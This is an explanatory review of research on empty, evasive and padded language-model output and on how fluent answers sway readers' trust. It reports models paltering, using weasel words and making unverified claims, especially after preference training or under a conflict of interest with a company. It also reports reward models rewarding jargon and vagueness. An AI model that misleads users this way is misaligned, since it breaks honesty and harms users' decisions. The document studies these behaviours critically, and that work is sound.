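People also found the forms hard to recognise. When ten participants rated each of 30 scenarios, their agreement was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and 0.03 for weasel words, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model judge matched the majority verdict on empty rhetoric 70% of the time. It matched every verdict on which at least 80% of the participants agreed, so it seems reliable in clear cases. In a second study, participants saw the judge's reasoning first and agreed with it about 90% of the time. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this probably influenced the participants.

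### The Bullshit Index

The same paper introduces the Bullshit Index, which measures indifference as a weak link between what a model believes and what it claims. For each statement, p is the probability the model gives to the statement being true when asked directly, and y is 1 if the model claims that it is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. The index is

> BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q))

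Here μ₁ is the average belief in the statements the model claimed were true, μ₀ is the average belief in those it claimed were false, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claimed were true. The quantity r is an ordinary correlation, which runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose an assistant answers four questions about a phone. The last three columns give three ways it might answer.

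| Feature | Belief that the phone has it | Claims follow belief | Claims ignore belief | Claims reverse belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5G | 0.9 | yes | yes | no |
| Waterproof case | 0.7 | yes | no | no |
| Headphone socket | 0.3 | no | no | yes |
| Removable battery | 0.1 | no | yes | yes |
| **Correlation r** | | 0.95 | 0 | −0.95 |
| **Bullshit Index** | | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

In the first case, the average belief is 0.8 for the features it claimed and 0.2 for the rest. The standard deviation is 0.316 and q is 0.5, so r = 0.6/0.316 × 0.5 = 0.95. The liar in the last column gets the same low index as the honest assistant, but r has the opposite sign. Frankfurt's account requires the low index because a liar's claims also depend on the truth.

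The index distinguishes a mistake that fits the model's own probabilities from a claim that those probabilities don't support. If the model assigns a high probability to the phone having 5G and claims that it does, the index stays low even if the phone lacks 5G. An assistant that claims all four features may be the most indifferent to the truth, but its index is undefined because there are no unclaimed features to average for μ₀.

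Another limitation is that the index measures sincerity, not emptiness. "The phone offers features to suit many lifestyles" makes no claim about 5G, so there is no y to put into the formula. An assistant could give a firm, detailed answer to every question and score 1, or write truthful padding around a few sincere claims and score close to 0. Even as a measure of sincerity, the index depends on the probabilities being a fair measure of belief, and Liang and colleagues admit that they may not be.

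The index reached 0.95 for GPT-4o mini and 0.99 for GPT-4o on BullshitEval, but those figures are hard to interpret. The researchers used only scenarios with a known drawback and recorded whether the assistant disclosed it. If the models believed nearly all the drawbacks were real, the small differences in belief were probably mostly noise, and the index could be close to 1 even for a model that disclosed most of the drawbacks. The paper's table of these results also lists correlations ten times too large for the index values beside them.

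### Effects of preference training and written-out reasoning

Liang and colleagues tested the effect of RLHF in a simulated shop. The user sees the prices of three products and asks about a feature. The assistant also has a feature list, which shows that the cheapest product has the feature, shows that it lacks it, or has no entry for it. They tested Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. This table gives the share of cases in which Llama 3 8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

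| What the list shows | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No entry | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose from 0.38 to 0.67. Liang and colleagues found that the training changed the models' claims more than their beliefs, so the models had become less truthful rather than less accurate in what they believed. Satisfaction also rose, and over 80% of responses got the top rating.

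In one conversation, a user asked which of three televisions had an OLED screen. Before RLHF, the model replied that the list gave no panel type for two of them and that the third was not OLED. After RLHF, it wrote that those two "could potentially deliver superior picture quality" and described deep blacks and vibrant colours, but did not state whether either had an OLED screen.

In the shop, empty rhetoric rose by 39.8%, weasel words by 26.8%, unverified claims by 55.6% and paltering by 57.8%. On BullshitEval, the increases for Llama 3 8B were only about 7% to 10%. These smaller figures are probably a better guide to what happens outside the shop, although they come from one small model with one kind of preference training.

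The researchers also estimated how much each form reduced the value users got from their purchases. The harm from paltering nearly doubled after RLHF, from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, making it the most harmful form. Empty rhetoric had no significant effect before or after RLHF. This suggests that empty text misleads buyers less than a half-truth does, but the estimate covers only the quality of the decision, not the time people spend reading.

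Telling models to write out their reasoning before responding to BullshitEval increased empty rhetoric and paltering in all six models tested. Empty rhetoric rose most in GPT-4o mini, by about 21%, and by roughly 4% to 13% in the other five. Most models used fewer weasel words, and the effect on unverified claims varied. The Bullshit Index did not change significantly, though it was already so high that it had little room to rise. Nearly all of these models date from 2024 and reasoned only because they were prompted to, so the result may not hold for current models trained extensively to reason.

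When the assistant had a conflict of interest because it had to serve both the user and a company, all four forms increased. Unverified claims rose by over 26% in GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On political questions, weasel words were the most common form, though some may have been reasonable, since "some people argue" can accurately describe a dispute.

### Measuring density, relevance and repetition

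Information theory offers a more direct way to think about emptiness. If a reader thinks a statement has probability p of being true, they gain −log₂ p bits of information when they accept it. A statement they thought had a 50% chance of being true provides one bit. A statement they were already 99% sure of provides about 0.014 bits, so about 70 of these would provide as much information as the first. A false statement can score as highly as a true one if the reader believes it, so this measure treats emptiness and error separately.

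Nobody can look up these probabilities for a real reader, so researchers use substitutes. Token entropy measures how unpredictable the next token is to a language model. It can detect stock phrases, but it measures how surprising the wording is, not the claim, so random words would score very well. Propositional idea density is the number of verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions, which roughly correspond to separate ideas, divided by the total number of words. "Pasta cooks in cooler water" has three of these in five words, a density of 0.60. "Pasta genuinely rewards and deeply satisfies cooks" tells a cook nothing, yet it has a higher density of 0.71, with five in seven words.

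Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, combined such measures with expert judgement. They asked 19 people from fields such as writing, journalism, linguistics and philosophy what makes a text slop. Nine mentioned irrelevance, seven factual errors, seven repetition and five low density. The researchers organised the answers into seven codes under three themes:

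- **Information utility:** density and relevance.
- **Information quality:** factuality and bias.
- **Style quality:** structure (which includes repetition and formulaic sentences), coherence and tone (which includes verbosity and needlessly complex words).

Professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries, said whether each was slop, and marked the passages that matched a code. Some articles were written by people, some by AI, and some by AI told to avoid the usual signs. Editors marked faults in the human articles too, so slop is not a reliable sign of AI authorship.

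The three editors in the main annotation hardly agreed on which texts were slop. Kappa for the three pairs of editors was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11, where 0 is chance agreement. Shaib and colleagues note that kappa can be misleadingly low when a label is uncommon, but the editors applied this one to about 36% of the articles, and an alternative measure designed for that problem reached only 0.21. The editors agreed more on where the faults were. Between 64% and 80% of the passages that one editor marked overlapped with a passage that another had marked. These percentages are not corrected for chance, and editors who mark a lot of text will overlap more often.

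Agreement also varied by code. On the alternative measure, it was 0.75 for factuality and 0.55 for density, but 0.24 for relevance and 0.15 for structure. Kappa was no higher than 0.18 for any code. The density result is mildly encouraging because it suggests that editors can often agree that a text says little for its length, even if they disagree about whether to call it slop.

The faults associated with a slop label varied by type of text. Irrelevance was the strongest predictor overall, followed by low density and poor tone, but in short answers factual errors and poor structure mattered most. A slop rate therefore includes both false and empty text, in proportions that vary by task.

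Software did badly at the same job. Classifiers based on text features reached an AUROC of at most 0.68, and the best ones relied on syntax, not on measures of density or repetition. GPT-5, given the same guide as the editors, labelled 8% of texts as slop, while people labelled about 35%. It found only 12% of the texts that people had labelled as slop. When the researchers asked it about one code at a time, it found faults in about the right share of articles but highlighted different passages, covering only 3% of the text that the editors had marked.

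Liang and colleagues used o3-mini to judge empty rhetoric in *Machine Bullshit*, but Shaib and colleagues found that o3-mini's agreement with the editors on slop was only 0.03, which casts some doubt on the *Machine Bullshit* counts. The tasks differ, since empty rhetoric is a narrower label and Liang and colleagues compared the judge with a majority of ten people. But a developer who wants to reward a model for saying more in fewer words doesn't yet have a judge that can be trusted to recognise when the model has done so.

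### "Workslop"

Researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab coined "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but "lacks the substance to meaningfully advance a given task", a definition very close to Wyatt's. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that 40% of 1,150 US desk workers surveyed in August and September 2025 had received workslop in the previous month. They estimated that it made up 15.4% of the work they received and that each case took nearly two hours to deal with.

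The published figures on workslop don't all match. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"* gives 1,004 respondents in its text and 1,150 under its chart. BetterUp reports that 53% of employees admitted at least some of the work they send may be workslop. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) reports that 18% of those who use AI at work admitted sending AI content that was "unhelpful, low effort or low quality". The wording of the question may explain much of the difference between the two percentages.

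BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, or over $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. If 40% of employees are affected, the total is 10,000 × 0.40 × $186 × 12, or $8.9 million. Using the 41% in The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside* brings it above $9 million. A larger problem is that the calculation relies on people's memory of how long they spent on bad documents.

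Respondents also had to judge whether a colleague had used AI, and the survey doesn't compare the documents they received with the weak memos people wrote before chatbots. BetterUp sells coaching as a remedy on the same page as the results. The survey is reasonable evidence that many office workers feel they receive polished documents with little in them, but much weaker evidence of how much AI has added to the problem or what it costs.

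### Fifty words, clause by clause

Suppose someone asks, "Should I keep bread in the fridge?" and gets this answer, another invented specimen:

> Storing bread properly is an important consideration for many households. While refrigeration offers certain advantages, it may also have some drawbacks, and the right choice depends on a range of factors. Ultimately, understanding how you use your bread will help you find the storage method that works best for you.

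| Clause | What it asserts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Storing bread properly is an important consideration for many households | Many people care how they store bread | Any answer; the person asking already cares |
| While refrigeration offers certain advantages | The fridge has at least two advantages | What they are |
| it may also have some drawbacks | Drawbacks are possible | Whether there are any, and what they are |
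| and the right choice depends on a range of factors | Several things matter | Which things, and how they affect the choice |
| Ultimately, understanding how you use your bread will help you | The reader's habits matter | Which habits favour the fridge |
| find the storage method that works best for you | Some method is best | Which one |

A useful answer takes twelve words: "No, the cold slows mould, but it makes bread go stale faster." Each part could have been false, and a reader might well have believed that the cold keeps bread fresh, so the answer can change what they do.

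A quick way to test a clause is to deny it. Hardly anyone would believe that bread storage depends on no factors, so saying that it depends on a range of factors provides almost no information. Another test is to change the subject. Replacing "bread" with "cheese" throughout the specimen leaves every clause about as plausible as before but makes the twelve-word answer wrong. The fifth clause is the hardest to judge. It implies that someone who eats a loaf in a day needs different advice from someone who takes a week, but leaves the reader to supply that advice, so editors might disagree about whether it is padding.

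## Why models write more than the question needs

Padding like that in the bread answer has at least two causes. Preference training can reward it, because people and reward models often score the more elaborate of two answers higher. Models also tend to write more when they are unsure. Separately, some requests would produce an enormous answer from any model that simply obeyed them.

### What reward models prefer

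Long answers often contain more information than short ones, so preferring them isn't necessarily a mistake. To separate form from content, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues built pairs of answers meant to differ in only one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025). For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both answers in a pair were rewrites.

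One plain answer is "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The longer version has 41 words instead of 10 and replaces "strengthens muscles" with "muscular fortification". It also mentions exercising for at least 30 minutes a day, which the short version doesn't, so the two differ in content as well as length.

Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with the choices of four reward models and three chatbots acting as judges. The models preferred the answer with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer answer 60.1% of the time. People also liked the lists, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs, so the higher figure for lists doesn't indicate a worse problem. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, which is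 worse than chance. Disagreement averaged 39.4% over all five features.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how well each feature predicted a preference. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. They describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's choices, but the difference in sign matters more, because it means that on average people slightly disfavoured these features while the model favoured them.

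The training data may be part of the cause. In 2,500 examples from the collection used to train all four reward models, when only one of two answers had a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model can learn such an imbalance as a shortcut, and RLHF can then amplify it, as it can with assured wording. The researchers suggest that raters penalise vague, broad statements less because such statements are harder to prove false.

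### Comparing answers of different lengths

Developers also use automatic judges to rank chatbots, so a chatbot can rise in the ranking by writing more. A length-controlled comparison estimates which chatbot would win if their answers were equally long. Suppose a judge compares chatbots A and B on 100 questions:

| | Questions | Wins for A | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer is longer | 80 | 52 | 65% |
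| A's answer is shorter | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| All questions | 100 | 59 | 59% |

A leads only because it wrote the longer answer more often. The longer answer won 65% of the time whichever chatbot wrote it, so giving the first two rows equal weight puts A's win rate at (65 + 35)/2, or 50%. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, an automatic chatbot ranking, uses the size of each length difference instead of two groups, and estimates the win rate for answers of equal length.

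If A's longer answers won because they included a useful warning or example, this correction removes some of the credit A deserved.

### Padding as a sign of uncertainty

People who are unsure of an answer often talk around it. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, looked for similar behaviour in 14 models and called it "verbosity compensation". They define an answer as verbose if fewer tokens could express the same meaning. Software can't easily test that, so they used only questions whose right answer has at most three words. They told the models to be as concise as possible and counted any answer of more than three tokens as verbose.

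The questions came from five datasets, covering research papers, stories, collections of documents and exam subjects. Every model gave some verbose answers on every dataset. Llama 3 70B had the lowest average rate, at 13.6%. GPT-4o's rate ranged from 15% on exam questions to 50% on stories. The researchers sorted the verbose answers into five patterns, four of which appear below. The fifth is unnecessary formatting, such as added symbols.

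| Pattern | Question | Right answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring the answer | What is the size of the dataset? | 3029 | "It is very large" |
| Repeating the question | Which genus has more species, Dracula or Pistacia? | Dracula | "Pistacia has more species" |
| Listing options | What costumes are the teenagers forced to wear? | Bunny costumes | "Pig, donkey, rabbit" |
| Adding detail | Which NFL player has the best time over 40 yards? | Jakeem Grant | "Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds" |

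Zhang and colleagues scored accuracy by the share of the right answer's words that appeared in the response, so extra words couldn't lower the score. On questions about research papers, concise answers averaged 62.8% and verbose ones 42.4%. Across all models and datasets the gap was 12 points, and the largest was 27.6 points, for Llama 3 70B on research papers. Verbose answers scored higher in only 7 of the 70 combinations of model and dataset.

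Some of this gap may come from how the researchers chose the questions. Every right answer is short, so a model that confidently names the wrong thing will count as verbose if that thing has a long name, even though the answer contains no hesitation or padding.

The link with uncertainty is more direct evidence. The researchers measured uncertainty in four models, using token probabilities for three open models and disagreement between repeated answers for a closed one. In all four, uncertainty rose with the length of the answer, and it rose sharply at around three tokens. Individual cases suggest a mechanism. When a model is sure, one informative token, such as the first digit of a number, has a much higher probability than the rest. The probabilities are flatter when the model is unsure, so a safe word such as "Average" may come out on top. A sentence can't end there, so the model has to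 keep writing. But the link is still a correlation, and difficult questions might cause both the uncertainty and the length.

The proposed fix uses length as a warning. A cheaper model answers first, and if its answer is verbose, the software asks a stronger model instead. With Mistral 7B followed by GPT-4o, 16% of the final answers were verbose on average, compared with 29% for GPT-4o alone. The pair can be verbose less often than GPT-4o alone because the final answer is verbose only if both models pad their answers. On the story questions, Mistral was verbose 41.4% of the time and GPT-4o 50.4%. If they had padded independently, both would have been verbose on 20.9% of the questions, and the actual figure was 21.0%. So on this dataset, padding seems to have depended more on the model than on the question.

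This method can't catch a wrong answer that is short. It also works only for questions that can be answered in a few words, since a long answer to a request for an essay doesn't suggest that it is wrong.

### Prompts that trigger runaway length

Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid (2026), in *BenchOverflow*, tested nine kinds of ordinary request that lead to extremely long output. None relies on tricks to get round a model's rules. One kind sets a huge target, such as 1,200 trivia questions in a single response. Others ask for every member of a vast category, an endless poem or the full text of a book. The rest ask for several layers of detail, extended role play, every step of a long calculation, a long text in another format, or material that uses many tokens, such as the numbers from 1 to 10,000 written out in words.

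The researchers gave nine models 100 prompts of each kind, ran each prompt four times, and capped every answer at 5,000 tokens. All nine wrote far more than they did for ordinary chat requests. Prompts that stated a target or asked for token-heavy material led them to reach the limit most often. Such long answers can be expensive for whoever pays for the tokens, and many such requests at once could slow a service for other users. The answers aren't verbose in the usual sense, though, because someone who asks for 1,200 questions presumably wants that many.

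Refusing a request didn't guarantee a short answer. Models sometimes apologised that a task would take too long, offered a short version, and then wrote several thousand tokens. But they refused some of the impossible requests briefly, such as one to write out every 32-bit binary number, of which there are more than four billion.

The baseline of ordinary chat requests is more relevant to padding. Claude Sonnet used 310 tokens on average and GPT-5 used 1,933, yet a model acting as judge rated 90% of Claude's answers and 93% of GPT-5's as full answers. The lengths may not be comparable, because OpenAI's token counts include the hidden reasoning GPT-5 does before it answers.

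### Whether asking for brevity improves accuracy

If padding often accompanies errors, asking for shorter answers might reduce both, but the results of two experiments seem to conflict. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) found that requiring short answers made large models much more accurate. In *Phare*, a set of tests by the company Giskard, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) found that asking for short answers made models more likely to present falsehoods as fact. Feiglin and colleagues provide a third comparison by repeating the ordinary chat requests with a reminder to be concise.

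| | Hakim | Le Jeune and colleagues | Feiglin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 115 benchmark problems that small models had answered better than large ones | 876 questions based on satire | 100 ordinary chat requests |
| Models | Three small and four large | 17, none of them reasoning models | Nine, including GPT-5 |
| Instruction | Under 50 words for mathematics; a letter and one sentence for multiple choice | "Briefly", "in a few words" and similar | Be concise and precise, without unnecessary elaboration |
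| A good answer | Matches the known answer | Doesn't present the satire as fact | Fully answers the request |
| Effect of brevity | Large models rose from 40% to 67%; small ones fell from 84% to 81% | 11 models did significantly worse, by up to 20% | Full answers became less common for eight models |

Hakim had 31 models answer 1,485 problems, then tested whether asking large models for brevity helped on the 7.7% where small models had done better. An improvement was likely because the large models had done unusually badly on those problems, so almost any change of prompt might have helped. Hakim also chose large models that strongly tended to over-elaborate, and calls the result an upper bound. Even if brevity did no harm on the other problems, a gain of 26 points on 7.7% of the full set would raise overall accuracy by only about two points.

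For multiple-choice questions, the brief prompts specified the answer's format as well as its length. The normal prompt contained only the question and the word "Answer", while the brief prompt asked for a letter and one sentence. The grading software marked an answer wrong if it couldn't find a letter, so some of the gain may have come from clearer formatting. In a manual check of 200 random answers, the software had read 98.5% correctly. But grading failures could be more common among the 115 selected problems, because an answer marked wrong for its format looks the same as an answer that is actually wrong.

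The reading test is a partial check on the formatting explanation. Its normal prompt already told models to answer only "Yes" or "No", and the brief prompt left the gap between small and large models about the same (23.5 points before, 24.3 after). Hakim's explanation is instead that reading questions need some elaboration. Formatting is a less convincing explanation for mathematics, where the brief prompt didn't specify a form for the final answer. With that prompt, large models went from 13 points behind the small ones to 8 points ahead, though on only 13 problems.

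Le Jeune and colleagues tested whether models accept false claims in a question, which is narrower than hallucination in general. One question, based on a satirical story, asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party wins the elections. A model fails if it treats the plan as real. One model named Italy and described a secret agreement between the two governments. The researchers have not published a comparison of brief and normal instructions for ordinary factual questions, so the result doesn't show that a short answer about the capital of Australia is less reliable than a long one.

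The reminder to be concise mostly made answers less detailed. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers shrank from 647 tokens to 51, and the share rated as full answers fell from 93% to 55%. Nearly all the rest were partial answers rather than failures to answer. Claude Sonnet's answers shrank by about two thirds, and its share of full answers fell from 90% to 77%. GPT-5's share did not fall, but its output also shrank the least, by 29%. A model rated the answers for completeness, so a brief answer could score lower even if it told some users all they wanted to know.

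The three results are therefore compatible. Brevity seems safest when the question is sound and has a short answer, and riskier when the user has made a mistake or needs the details.

### Whether a false premise needs a long answer

Giskard attributes its result to corrections taking more words than made-up answers. Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, argues that a model told to be brief must choose between inventing something short and appearing unhelpful. This explanation sounds reasonable, but Giskard didn't test it separately.

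The word limit can't be the whole explanation, because a correction can be very short. "I know of no such plan" is six words, and the judges had instructions to accept a reply that the model wasn't aware of the event. The instruction to "answer in a few words" may also imply that a short answer exists. For a question that begins "Which country", the obvious short answer is the name of a country.

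The two kinds of satirical question could help test Dora's explanation. Some contain a false premise, such as one asking who was the first canine president of the United States. Others are sensible questions with an absurd answer in the satirical source, such as yoga as the second most common cause of death. If short answers do harm because they leave no room for a correction, the harm should occur mostly on questions with a false premise. Le Jeune and colleagues report results for the two kinds together.

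Giskard's later results suggest that more room to write isn't enough to stop models from accepting false premises. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) covers newer models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. Reasoning models were better at rejecting false claims that users stated outright, but had no statistical advantage on leading questions and subtle false premises. They could reason at length before answering and still often accepted the premise. Berenstein doesn't report a new test of brevity, so it's unclear whether these models get worse when told to be brief.

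A developer who asks a model for short answers could also tell it that it may reject the question. None of the brevity studies tested this, but it may help, because in Kim and colleagues' experiment one line allowing "I don't know" greatly reduced confident errors.

### Length in the answer and in the reasoning

A request for a short answer can also make a model leave out the working that leads to it. This matters most for models without a separate reasoning stage, because any steps they write are part of the answer. In Hakim's third condition, which allowed only a final answer, accuracy was lower than in the brief condition: 62% rather than 67% in large models, and about 70% rather than 81% in small ones. Some working helped, even on problems chosen because large models seemed to write too much.

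Long reasoning isn't reliably better either. Zhang and colleagues asked two models to reason in steps of no more than ten tokens and counted a response as verbose if any step was longer. Verbose responses again scored lower, by 11 to 25 points. A model may write longer steps on harder problems, so this doesn't show that the long steps caused the errors.

A developer can ask a reasoning model for a short final answer without limiting the length of its reasoning. These studies don't show how well that works, because none of them varied the length of the reasoning and the length of the answer separately.

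### Changing the training and the guidance

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the preference for padding from reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add that feature to the answer people had rejected. They then trained the reward model to prefer the chosen answer to the altered one.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
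|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. Disagreement over length fell only slightly. Disagreement over lists and flattery rose because the training overcorrected. The reward models had already rated lists about as highly as people did, and flattery lower than people did, so there was no excess preference to remove.

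The altered answer in each new pair was already the worse one, so the reward model learns that jargon doesn't make up for a poor answer, but not that a good answer is better without jargon. The researchers didn't use the retrained reward models to train a chatbot, so it isn't known how much shorter or clearer its answers would be.

Hakim suggests penalising elaboration only on questions that have concise answers, which would avoid penalising long answers to requests that need them. A developer's written guidance can also encourage length. According to Feiglin and colleagues, the 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, sometimes favours longer outputs that people can use immediately. This makes sense for computer programs, which may not run if they are incomplete. Feiglin and colleagues think this emphasis may help explain why GPT-5 rarely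 resisted most of their requests for huge outputs, but they couldn't check because they had no access to its training.

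## How fluent and confident wording affects readers' trust

Extra length makes an answer slower to read and can also make it more convincing. The harm depends on what the reader does with the answer, so it helps to separate trust from reliance. Readers trust an answer when they think it is probably right, and rely on it when they use it, for example by copying a date into an essay. They may rely on an answer they doubt if they are in a hurry, or look up one they believe if they have time.

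Reliance is appropriate when people follow right advice and reject wrong advice, so measuring it requires two figures. Suppose people follow 90% of a chatbot's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. A warning that lowers both figures to 50% would reduce overreliance, but people would also reject half of the right answers. A better remedy would lower only the share of wrong answers that people follow.

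### Sure wording and long explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can judge an answer from its text. They gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The researchers also recorded each model's internal probability for its answer, which participants didn't see.

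With the models' usual explanations, participants did little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. They also overestimated how often the models were right, perhaps partly because of the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and someone used to easier questions would expect a higher score.

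In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations that varied in wording and length. The model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and gave a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or a bare statement of about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Surer wording and greater length both made participants more confident in the answer. But the long explanations didn't help them find the errors. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the statistical test favoured no real difference. Like fluency, a plausible explanation is weak evidence that an answer is right, because a model can also write one for a wrong answer.

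A friendly or chatty style may have a similar effect. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when it gave them misinformation. The style weakened what the researchers call the negative machine heuristic, a belief that machines lack human qualities such as intuition. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that a warm chatbot changed people's reliance as well as their trust, leading them to agree with more of its incorrect answers.

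### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether people still decline to answer a question when a chatbot suggests an answer. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Everyone got the same six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that online text seldom mentions, and their model, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all of them wrong.

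Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers counted blanks and random typing as declining, but counted a hedged guess such as "green?" as an answer. In Study 1a, participants could ask the live model the question, and in the later studies they saw one of three answers it had given earlier. They saw the model's advice only if they asked for it, except in Study 4, where it appeared automatically.

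The percentages below are for people who had no money at stake. The participant numbers for Studies 2 to 4 also include groups that had money at stake.

| Study | Participants | Declined to answer, without AI → with AI | Answered correctly, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% → 6% | Not given |
| 1b | 310 | 44% → 3% | Not given |
| 2 | 812 | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 3 | 843 | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
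| 4 | 853 | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |

Across Studies 2 to 4, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. In Study 2, wrong answers rose from 55 to 89 per 100 questions. Of the 34 additional errors, 16 match the fall in "I don't know" answers and 18 match the fall in right answers. The advice therefore led people to give wrong answers both where they would have said "I don't know" and where they would have been right.

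Participants in Study 2 also rated their confidence after each question, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. People gave a rating even when they declined to answer, which may have lowered the average without AI but can't explain much of the gap. Even if every "I don't know" had been rated zero, the remaining answers would have averaged only about 36.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people more readily think they know enough to respond when they see a fluent answer. But they didn't vary the fluency, and they acknowledge that people may simply trust AI or find it easier to commit once an answer is available. The experiments also had no group that saw the same wrong answers on a web page or heard them from a friend, so some of the effect may come from having any answer on the screen.

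### Following right and wrong advice

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured appropriate reliance, meaning whether people follow an assistant when it is right and reject its answer when it is wrong. They used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting one, with a short explanation. It was right about half the time.

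In the first of three experiments, 359 people each attempted seven puzzles in a laboratory. Those without the assistant got 45.8% right. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

These averages include puzzles on which people never opened the chat, and they consulted the assistant on only about half. If the assistant affected accuracy only when people consulted it, its wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where they did.

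Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across the three experiments, with 1,372 participants, they counted 73% of the cases in which someone consulted a wrong assistant as surrender. The figure probably overstates how often people stopped thinking. The assistant gave wrong answers that people tend to give unaided, such as 10 cents, so someone who had already settled on that answer would count as surrendering when the assistant agreed. So would someone who thought hard about the explanation and found it persuasive.

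People who scored higher on a questionnaire about trust in AI consulted the assistant more and followed more of its wrong answers, while people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer. These are correlations, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Shaw and Nave didn't test whether humanlike cues cause surrender.

Access to the assistant also raised participants' average confidence in their own answers from 65.3% to 77.0%. Part of that rise was justified, because the assistant raised average accuracy from about 46% to 51% even though it was wrong half the time. Overconfidence still grew by about 6 percentage points.

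An experiment with videos found no such rise in confidence. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) had 917 people answer questions about short news and history videos in three rounds. Some had only the videos, while others could also ask an assistant running Gemini 3 Flash. For one group, the assistant was helpful for two rounds and then, without warning, gave plausible wrong answers in the third.

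In that last round, people who hadn't watched the part of the video that contained the answer got only about 20% right. Those who had watched it scored just 5 to 9 points lower than the group without AI. People chose for themselves whether to watch, so careful people may have done better for other reasons too. Average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 in every condition. That left little room for it to rise, but it also didn't fall when the answers were wrong.

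### Disclaimers and warnings

Many chatbots carry a general notice that they can make mistakes. In October 2023, researchers in Germany showed 508 adults a chat about nanoparticles in sunscreen, and gave half of them a disclaimer about the chatbot's unknown data sources and possible quality problems. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how participants judged the chatbot and its information. But everything in the chat was correct, so lower trust would not have protected anyone from an error. And because the study measured attitudes, it can't show whether a disclaimer changes what people do.

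Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had 419 participants rate answers that were genuine or contained a minor or major hallucination, with or without a warning of possible inaccuracies. The warning made people better at detecting the hallucinations and didn't significantly change how truthful they found the genuine answers. The two studies are compatible, since both found little effect on correct text. People may pay more attention to a warning beside a few answers in an experiment than to one they have seen under every reply for a year.

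### Honest wording and confidence scores

Wording helps only if it varies with the model's chance of being right, which neither a general notice nor constant hedging does. To estimate the benefit, Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed their second experiment using only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. There, readers' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

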